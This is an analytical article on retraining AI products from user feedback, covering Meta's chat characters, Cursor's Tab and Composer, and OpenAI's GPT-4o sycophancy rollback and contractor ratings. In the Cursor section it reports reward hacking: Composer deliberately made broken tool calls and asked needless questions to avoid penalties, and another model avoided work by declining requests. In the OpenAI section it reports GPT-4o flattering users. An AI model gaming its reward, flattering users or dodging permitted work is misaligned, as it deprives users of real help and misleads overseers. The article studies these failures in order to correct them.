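The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Users tend to tap a heart when a conversation ends well, and replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data, so the assistant learned to end conversations.

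The measure Meta was trying to raise went up, unlike in version 12. Goodbyes do attract hearts, as the classifier predicted, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't have solved the problem. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, which would still reward a goodbye when the user is leaving. They also found that the classifier was poor at telling true replies from false ones and considered it useful mainly for improving tone.

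### Engagement as a goal

Nie and colleagues argue that social chat needs a different measure of progress from assistants, which have tests with correct answers. They describe the characters' purpose as entertainment, social connection and well-being. That purpose also suits Meta's business, since AI characters are part of a plan to make the company's platforms "more entertaining and engaging", according to GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this*. There is a reasonable case for engagement as a measure, because people don't have to talk to a character and will probably stop if they find it dull or annoying.

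People can also keep talking for reasons that don't benefit them. A character that gives half an answer will get another message asking for the rest. Depth also increases when someone chats with a character instead of sleeping or calling a friend. The user signals conflict, since predicted hearts favor ending a conversation and predicted continuation favors prolonging it. Neither directly measures whether the conversation helped the user.

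Meta asks annotators which reply is more engaging, so their answers don't measure users' well-being. The company also checks for unsafe replies, needless refusals and failures to follow instructions, but it reports no measure of well-being from its A/B tests. The tests last a week, which is too short to detect effects on sleep or friendships.

Courts have considered a similar question about Meta's older products. *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports on a federal trial in which four states accused the company of deliberately designing features of Instagram and Facebook to get children hooked. Meta's lawyer said the company takes children's mental health seriously and tries to act on it. A week later, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Meta had agreed to sweeping changes to protect children.

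Meta could test the assumption for its characters by keeping a random group of users on an older version for several months. It could ask people in both groups whether their conversations were worth the time, and how they were sleeping and getting on with friends. If people on the newer version were more engaged but gave less favorable answers, Meta would have overoptimized engagement itself.

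## Cursor: retraining a coding assistant on what users accept

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has retrained models on its users' reactions in cycles of a few hours, whereas Meta trained a new version of its characters' model about once a month. Cursor doesn't have to wait for annotators, because developers accept, reject and edit the code it suggests as part of their work. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

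Cursor has described this kind of training for two products. Tab predicts a developer's next code change and suggests it, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a written request.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Often the code so far gives too little information to predict what the developer will do, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, at one time used a small separate model to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. They published the account in September 2025 and illustrate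 the method with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The developer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The developer rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing, which earns zero, only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. To set a different threshold t, Cursor could use rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so 3 and −1 would also give 25%.

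The threshold depends on the zero reward for showing nothing as much as on the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions. If showing nothing had a reward of −0.25, Tab would do better to show any suggestion that had any chance of being accepted. If the reward were 0.2, Tab should show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance was above 45%. The score for "I don't know" similarly helps set the threshold for when a model should answer a question.

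The 25% threshold applies to each suggestion separately, so the overall acceptance rate should be higher. Three suggestions with acceptance chances of 30%, 50% and 70% would all pass, and developers would accept half of them on average.

Cursor's real reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account. Under the simple version, a one-line suggestion that developers accept 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.35, while a ten-line suggestion that they accept 30% of the time gets only 0.05. But the long one adds an average of three accepted lines and the short one only 0.6. GitHub ran into this problem with Copilot. *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on acceptance could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to count the characters that developers accept and keep. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the model then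 made its suggestions too long by padding them with comments.

### Why the data must come from the current model

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning based on this rule:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the developer's code, a is Tab's action (a particular suggestion or none), and R is the reward. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to action a in state s, and J is the model's average reward. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to raise J fastest. Cursor can estimate the right side by averaging over real requests.

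The average has to cover actions chosen by the current model. Suppose Tab keeps suggesting the variable "total" where developers want "total_price", and they reject it. After an update, Tab starts to suggest "total_price", but the old logs contain no reactions to that and many rejections of "total", which Tab now rarely suggests. Meta also found that recent conversations helped, though it changed models far less often.

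Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next training step. Jackson and colleagues say one such step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

These figures mean the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If developers had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The benefit was mostly fewer interruptions, which is what Cursor designed the reward to achieve. Cursor doesn't report how it ran the comparison or whether developers kept the code.

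### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
3. It updates all of the model's weights.
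4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The tests include CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the Cursor engineering team's own sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and has a much shorter description than the tasks in those benchmarks. Cursor also tests for specific habits, such as editing code when the user only asked a question. These tests are closer to daily work than most benchmarks, but Cursor's engineers may not be typical of its customers.

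Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The first two gains are small. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits stayed before, about 82% would stay afterwards. Cursor doesn't give margins of error or say how many training cycles produced the gains. Faster responses could also have made some users happier.

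Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated sessions, without customers' reactions. The model attempts coding tasks with the same tools it has in the product. Jackson and colleagues consider this effective, but point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions. Composer's score on CursorBench rose from 38.0 for the first version to 44.2 for version 1.5 and 61.3 for version 2. The technical report attributes these "compounding gains" to further pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning it describes takes place in simulated sessions. The scores are therefore poor evidence that user feedback produces compounding gains.

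### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer never received a negative reward for one. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Because these examples were discarded, training never discouraged broken calls. It did make ordinary failed attempts less probable, and some of that probability could shift to broken calls, even though they earned no positive reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

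In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose the reward was 1 for a kept edit, −1 for a deleted edit and 0 for a question. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept would have an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question would be better even if the request was clear. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to ask only then, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function, but did not publish the new one.

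A reward of zero for doing nothing suits Tab because a developer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. It would suit Composer less well, because a developer who has asked for a change is still waiting for it. Shopify's model learned to avoid requests in a similar way, by explaining why it couldn't help.

Cursor also had to correct odd behaviors in simulated training. Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used no tool except the terminal. The team monitors for such behaviors and adds rewards to discourage them.

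Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code will object. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, because users see a needless question at once but can't object to a fault they haven't noticed.

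### What an accepted edit tells Cursor

Acceptance shows that a developer thought a suggestion was worth having at that moment, but the developer may not have checked it yet. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), which reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for one company's completions, notes that developers often accept code and check it later. Acceptance also depends on the developer. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates.

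If Cursor calculated the reward an hour after a user accepted a completion, it would include most quick deletions. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined 53,600 edits that developers made after accepting completions. The number of edits dropped steeply after 15 minutes, and developers usually either kept nearly all of the accepted code or removed it completely.

Cursor also measures what happens after the first click. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to look for signs of dissatisfaction in users' replies. If the user moves on to the next feature, the agent probably succeeded, while a pasted error message suggests that it failed. Cursor uses both measures in A/B tests of the software around its models.

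But code can stay in a project and still be faulty. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% made it into a commit, a saved set of changes to a project. The researchers also ran an automatic scanner before and after each commit to count new security vulnerabilities.

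| Who wrote the committed code | Share of the agent's code committed | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | – | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (over 99% of it) | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Developers kept a larger share of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, yet that code had about three times as many vulnerabilities per line as jointly written code. A reward for kept code would therefore favor the less secure code. The comparison is observational, and people may leave everything to an agent on different kinds of projects. Baumann and colleagues also suggest that developers may have kept more of the code because they checked it less carefully. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so the figures may differ for Cursor.

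The evidence on what happens to agents' code later is mixed. In a study discussed in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects for a year. Developers removed or changed agents' lines at about the same rate as human-written ones, but made corrective fixes to agents' lines 1.49 times as often. Measuring only how much code was kept would have missed this difference. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result for fixes depended on how they classified the reasons for changes.

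They also analyzed 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, appeared to need changes sooner than human code under only one combination of measurement choices. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, whether its code appeared to need changes sooner depended on the statistical method. A company that uses a keep rate as a reward therefore has to decide carefully what counts as keeping code, for example whether a line still counts as kept when a developer only renames a variable in it.

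Cursor summarizes a University of Chicago study of organizations that already used its editor when the agent became the default mode. After the change, they merged 39% more pull requests than the trend in a comparison group would predict. The share they later reverted didn't change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. The agent apparently didn't cause a large increase in faults that developers quickly caught, but these figures don't include faults that nobody had found.

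### Faults that appear after the next version

Suppose a programmer at the bicycle shop accepts code that schedules annual brake checks by adding one to the year. The code works until a check falls on 29 February, because the next year has no such date. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) explains that problems in AI-written code are easy to accept in review because they often don't break the software immediately.

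Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. If a fault takes three weeks to appear and Cursor releases a version every five hours, the model that wrote the code will be about 100 versions out of date. By then, training will have rewarded the faulty edit and made similar ones more likely. The late complaint is also hard to use as a reward because the model that made the edit is no longer in use.

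Training on quick reactions could make hidden faults more common. Suppose an old version writes 100 faulty edits in 1,000, and developers notice 60 of them within the hour. A new version writes 120 in 1,000, but they look more convincing and developers notice only 30. The failure rate in the training data falls from 6% to 3%, while the true rate rises from 10% to 12%. Cursor hasn't reported such a case, but one would be hard to detect from its published measures.

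Late evidence can still be useful in a simulation. Cursor could turn the brake-check fault into a task with a test for 29 February and have the current model attempt it. The data would then come from the current model, and repeating the fault would lower its reward immediately. The company could also have experts test a random sample of accepted edits to estimate how many faults users miss.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and hear from users less often. They think the feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But users may look less closely. In *The Pulse*, Gergely reports Cursor data from 2026 showing that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Someone may still review that code before merging it into the main project. If nobody does,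 the code will count as a success in the keep rate until something breaks.

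## ChatGPT: thumbs-up rewards, flagged errors and paid reviewers

A person who enjoys a flattering answer from a chatbot may never learn what was wrong with it, whereas faulty code usually breaks eventually and someone finds the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users reported factual errors, and it pays people to read users' chats and rate the replies.

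### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This eagerness to please is called sycophancy. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

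OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning, combining rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's written rules for the model's behavior, and that users like. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT uses memory (what it remembers about a user from earlier chats) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

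Changes that look harmless separately can cause problems together. In a simplified example, a user plans to ride down a mountain pass on a bicycle with a squealing brake. The model can give a frank reply, advising them to get the brake checked first, or an agreeable one, praising their sense of adventure. Before the update, the frank reply's total reward is 0.5 higher. Each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.2 toward the agreeable reply. Any one change would leave the frank reply ahead by 0.3, but all three put the agreeable reply ahead by 0.1, so training makes replies like it more common.

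OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward and had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but it is more cautious about the cause. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings "likely" amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more definite. It said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that GPT-4o became overly supportive and disingenuous as a result.

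The best way to separate these causes would be to train the same update again without the thumbs reward, but neither account reports such an experiment. The ratings are a very plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

### Why the update passed its tests

| Check | Result before release | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
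| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Its measures couldn't show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off | OpenAI hadn't explicitly made sycophancy part of the testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and product usage. The tests were a poor check on an update that had trained the model to earn better ratings, because a rise in thumbs-ups would show that the training had worked but not that the answers had improved. Looking at personal conversations separately might not have helped either, since the rider whose plan the model praised could well give the reply a thumbs-up.

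Only the expert testers noticed anything odd. OpenAI released the update despite their doubts because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they often did, blocking every such update would hold back many good ones. A less disruptive response would be to test for the suspected problem before deciding whether to release.

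Such a test could measure sycophancy without ratings from the people being flattered. It would present the same plan to the model twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and measure how much more the model praises the plan when it belongs to the user.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of smaller updates. In its first account, it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help when people come to regret a flattering answer, but people can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that flatters them. Rewards for engagement, like those for Meta's characters, have a similar weakness.

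### Tests built from reported errors

A user's flag for a factual error is more specific than a thumbs-up, and OpenAI reports testing its models on flagged conversations. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on "especially challenging" flagged conversations. On a separate set of high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine, law and finance, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims. OpenAI doesn't say that it also uses the flags to train a hallucination classifier.

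The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI ran the test, but the company has described a suitable method for another purpose. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details. It had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each conversation, then labeled the replies automatically. Applied to factual errors, the method would work like this:

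1. A user tells ChatGPT that its last answer, about how to adjust a brake, is wrong.
2. OpenAI removes personal details and deletes the disputed answer, but keeps the messages before it.
3. The new model answers in its place.
4. A grader counts the false claims in the new answer.

The remaining messages include the old model's earlier replies, so the new model may repeat a mistake it wouldn't have made on its own. The test also ends before the user can respond.

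In other factuality tests, OpenAI has used an LLM judge with web access for the fourth step. Aigazine, a news site, reports the results for three models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

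About one GPT-5.2 response in 17 had a major error, even though fewer than one claim in 100 was incorrect. GPT-5.2's rate of incorrect claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 made incorrect claims more often than GPT-5 did.

At error rates this low, the judge's own mistakes can greatly change the result. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 0.5% of true ones. If the reported rates are 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2, the true rates would be about 1.3% and 0.4%, a larger improvement than reported. Now suppose it flags no true claims, and catches 80% of GPT-5.1's false claims but only 50% of GPT-5.2's, because the newer model's errors are subtler. The true rates would then be about 1.9% and 1.6%, and most of the improvement would disappear.

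Shorter answers can also lower the number of errors. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter and less wordy than its predecessor's, but doesn't say in the announcement whether the 37.3% reduction is in the number of inaccurate claims or in their share of all claims. If it is in the number, and the new answers contain, for example, 20% fewer claims, the inaccurate share fell by only about 22%. Users may still be better off with fewer false statements, but the gain in reliability would be smaller than the headline figure.

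### Why old failures flatter a new model

Flagged conversations favor the new model because they contain questions an earlier model got wrong. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The models are equally accurate. But users of the old model can flag only its mistakes, so every flagged question comes from the second row. If they flag all 100, the old model has 100 errors on this test and the new one has 60, an apparent improvement of 40%. The 40 questions that only the new model gets wrong aren't in the test, because the old model's users had no reason to flag them.

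The bias is smaller if the old model answers the flagged questions again, because some of its mistakes were due to chance and it won't repeat them. If it gets 80 of the 100 wrong the second time, the new model's apparent improvement shrinks to 25%. Some bias remains because the test still focuses on the old model's particular weaknesses.

OpenAI doesn't say which model's answers users had flagged, or whether GPT-5.3 Instant answered the questions again, so nobody outside the company can correct the 37.3% for this effect. The improvement was larger on the high-stakes prompts, which suggests that GPT-5.5 Instant's gains don't come only from using flagged conversations, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose those prompts either.

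A random sample of conversations would give a fairer comparison but contain few errors. Flagged conversations contain many more errors for the same amount of grading, so they are useful for checking whether known problems have returned. OpenAI could reduce the bias by adding conversations in which testers or early users found the new model failing, and having both models answer the whole set again.

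Flags also depend on what users notice. A user who believes a wrong answer about a bicycle brake won't report it, and a user who is wrong about the brake may report a correct answer. A test built from flags therefore contains mostly errors that users could recognize. OpenAI also has to keep the test conversations out of its training data.

### The people who read the chats

The contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies can notice some things that a thumbs-up doesn't record. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September, describes how hundreds of them work. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They then summarize what the user seems to want, and rate and critique a set of ChatGPT replies. Internal documents show that the contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic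 and not to present itself as human.

This could help with the problem in the 2025 update. A contractor has no emotional stake in the rider's plan, so is more likely to mark down a reply that praises it. The written summary may also help OpenAI detect ratings from people who misunderstood the question. But a contractor knows much less about the user's life than the user does, and may mistake a supportive reply to someone in distress for flattery.

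Some of that missing information comes from a "user memories summary" that can appear above the prompt. It describes what the person has used ChatGPT for, and sometimes where they may live. Contractors need details like these to judge personalized replies, such as those from GPT-5.5 Instant, which draws on past chats, files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. A contractor can't tell whether a recommended tea shop suits someone without knowing what kind of tea they like.

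The dashboard doesn't show usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that a version of its Privacy Filter model removes personal information first. OpenAI warns in its description of the model that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. Even without a name, an illness, an unusual job and a small town can together identify someone. Contractors have instructions to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but they have already read it by the time they do.

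Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, so their writers evidently didn't expect another person to read them. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users knew that people read their prompts.

When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI had stated in a help article before the story that authorized staff and service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user opts out, but few users would look there.

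European law may require more. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people before it passes on their data. The duty depends on the company's position, so it applies even if the recipient can't tell whose data it is. On this reading, the missing usernames don't excuse OpenAI from telling users, though whether the help page was enough is a separate question. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

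### Ratings written by AI

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors had been using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said colleagues used it "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

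The instructions prohibit AI, and reviewers who check other contractors' work may not even use Grammarly or AI translation. These reviewers look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes or very fast work. They may not use AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

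These accounts make it very likely that some AI-written ratings were submitted, but they don't show how many OpenAI trained on. The accounts also come from several projects, so the people reading users' chats may not have been involved. If a contractor pasted a user's chat into another company's chatbot, that company would receive a conversation the user had shared only with OpenAI.

A different contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. This may do less harm than quietly asking a chatbot, even though it sounds worse. Suppose careful raters prefer a frank reply to an agreeable one 60% of the time and supply 75% of the ratings. The table shows the effect of different sources for the other 25%. The last column is the difference between the two replies' scores that a reward model would learn from these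 choices with the loss described earlier.

| Source of the other 25% of ratings | Ratings that favor the frank reply | Score advantage of the frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| More careful people | 60% | 0.41 |
| People who choose at random | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| People who pick the reply they think is worse | 55% | 0.20 |
| A language model that picks the agreeable reply 80% of the time | 50% | 0 |

Random choices weaken the preference but can't reverse it. Saboteurs could reverse it only by supplying more than half of the ratings, whereas this language model could do so with a little more than a quarter. The 80% is an assumption, and a model with better judgment would do less harm or even rate better than careless people. The danger comes from a consistent bias, as when judges all miss the same errors.

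If the contractors use ChatGPT to help rate its replies, the reward model learns some of the current version's preferences, and training passes them on to the next version. If contractors then use that new version to help rate its own replies, a fault it doesn't detect, such as subtle flattery, is more likely to persist.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) connects the firings with model collapse, in which models get worse after training on text that other models wrote. It cites research in *Nature* showing that indiscriminate use of such text can remove information found in the original data, but adds that the 404 Media reports don't prove this has happened at OpenAI. Ratings also affect training differently from text, because they change which replies the model is likely to give but the model doesn't learn to imitate them.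 When contractors use AI to rate replies, the immediate loss is independent human judgment.

Teams often check LLM judges against human labels, but undisclosed AI ratings among those labels undermine the check. Suppose a judge agrees with people 75% of the time and with other language models 95% of the time. If 30% of the "human" labels came from a language model, the measured agreement would be 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 95 = 81%. The team would overestimate the judge and might rely on it for work that still needs people. The company would also have paid human wages, reportedly more than $50 an hour on some assignments, for ratings it could have generated much more cheaply itself.

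Checking whether contractors agree with one another could make the problem worse, since people who use the same chatbot will agree more often than people who think for themselves. OpenAI could include a few comparisons that experts can answer but popular chatbots usually get wrong. A contractor who repeatedly chose the chatbots' wrong answers would deserve a closer look, but not automatic dismissal, because people make some of the same mistakes.

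### What users can opt out of

As of late 2026, OpenAI may use conversations on personal ChatGPT accounts for training by default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains how to opt out. In the settings, under "Data controls", the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". The user's saved chats stay in their history. The setting has several exceptions and limits:

| Situation | Rule |
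|---|---|
| The user gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Temporary chat | Not used for training unless the user saves it as a regular chat; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes |
| Voice mode | A separate setting controls sharing for training |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | A separate setting covers the wider coding environment |
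| Daybreak, a program for sensitive security work | OpenAI may use content from these sessions even if the user has opted out |
| Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare accounts, and the service for developers | Not used for training by default |

Opting out applies to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI says authorized people may still read chats even after a user opts out, to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or handle legal matters. Deleting a chat normally removes it from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company has already separated it from the user's account and removed identifying details, or must keep it for legal or security reasons.

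Users who have opted out of training can easily trigger the exception for thumbs ratings by accident. Suppose one of them discusses their marriage with ChatGPT for an hour and gives a thumbs-down to one flattering reply. They meant to complain about that reply, but OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation. A short notice beside the buttons could explain this and let users send only the rating or only the last exchange.

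These rules probably also leave private conversations underrepresented in the training data, because people who discuss private matters have more reason to opt out or use temporary chats. But OpenAI said after the 2025 update that it had learned how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery can do particular harm. The company could pay volunteers to share such conversations, or have testers write realistic ones, and ask people who know the subject to rate the replies. Volunteers may not be typical users, but they would know that someone would read what they wrote.

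## Experiments on what repeated training amplifies

When users, reviewers and classifiers all miss the same kind of error, repeated training can make a product look far better than it is. In an invented example, a bicycle shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions from the shop's manuals and price lists. At first, 10% of the answers state a wrong price, 10% give outdated repair advice, and no answer does both. The shop's hallucination classifier catches 80% of the wrong prices but none of the outdated advice, because the advice matches an old manual that nobody has deleted. Each round of training removes 80% of the remaining wrong prices and none of the outdated advice.

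| | Wrong price | Outdated advice | True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| After one round | 2% | 10% | 12% | 1.6% |
| After two rounds | 0.4% | 10% | 10.4% | 0.32% |

After two rounds of training, the classifier finds an error in about one answer in 300, but about one in ten actually contains an error. The true error rate fell by almost half, while the measured rate fell by 96%. A team that trusted the measured rate might well stop checking for errors.

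Having a mechanic check a random sample of all the answers, including those the classifier passed, would reveal the gap. In 100 answers, the mechanic should find about ten errors. If the true error rate were 0.32%, the chance of finding three or more would be less than 1 in 200. A sample of 500 would give the true rate to within about three percentage points and provide about 50 examples of outdated advice for training a better classifier. However, a mechanic who learned the trade from the same old manual would approve the same bad advice.

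### A judge without the answer key

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, compared a judge's estimate of the error rate with the true rate in a real training loop. A small model answered school math problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged each answer without seeing the correct solution. An OpenAI model replaced the rejected answers, and the small model was then trained on the replacements. In every round, the judge estimated that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but according to the answer key, between 14% and 32% were. The true error rate stayed near 13% without training, so the loop was making the small model worse.

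The researchers ran this loop only once with these models, and a better training recipe might have improved the small model. But the gap between 3% and 14% or more is too large to be due to chance in a single run.

The judge also missed a larger share of wrong answers when the model it was checking was more capable. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, probably because a better model's mistakes are more convincing. On harder problems, a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, accepted fewer than one in ten wrong answers. However, it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so the company would pay for the expensive model on nearly half of its traffic.

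Rajput and colleagues explain the gap by where the training data come from. Only rejected answers produce corrections, so the errors that the judge accepts are never directly corrected. They predict that the true error rate will level off at or below

q₀ × β₀,

where q₀ is the error rate at the start and β₀ is the share of errors that the judge accepts. In the bicycle shop's case, q₀ is 20% and β₀ is 60%, which gives 12%. The shop's true rate ends up a little lower, near 10%, because training on the wrong prices that the classifier caught also fixes those it missed.

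The researchers couldn't test this prediction on real language models, because none of their loops improved the small model. In a simulation with a simple classification task, the formula gave a limit of 33%. The true error rate leveled off at 25%, while the judge's estimate was 4.6%.

In the same simulation, auditing a random 40% of the items and training on the errors lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because the judge could already assess most of those items. Using four judges with independent blind spots lowered it to 14%, but real LLM judges share too many errors to do as well. A random audit is still a good way to discover an unknown type of error, but once the shop knows that the problem is outdated advice, it will learn more from labeling answers about repairs than from another random sample.

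### Simulated users and harmful answers

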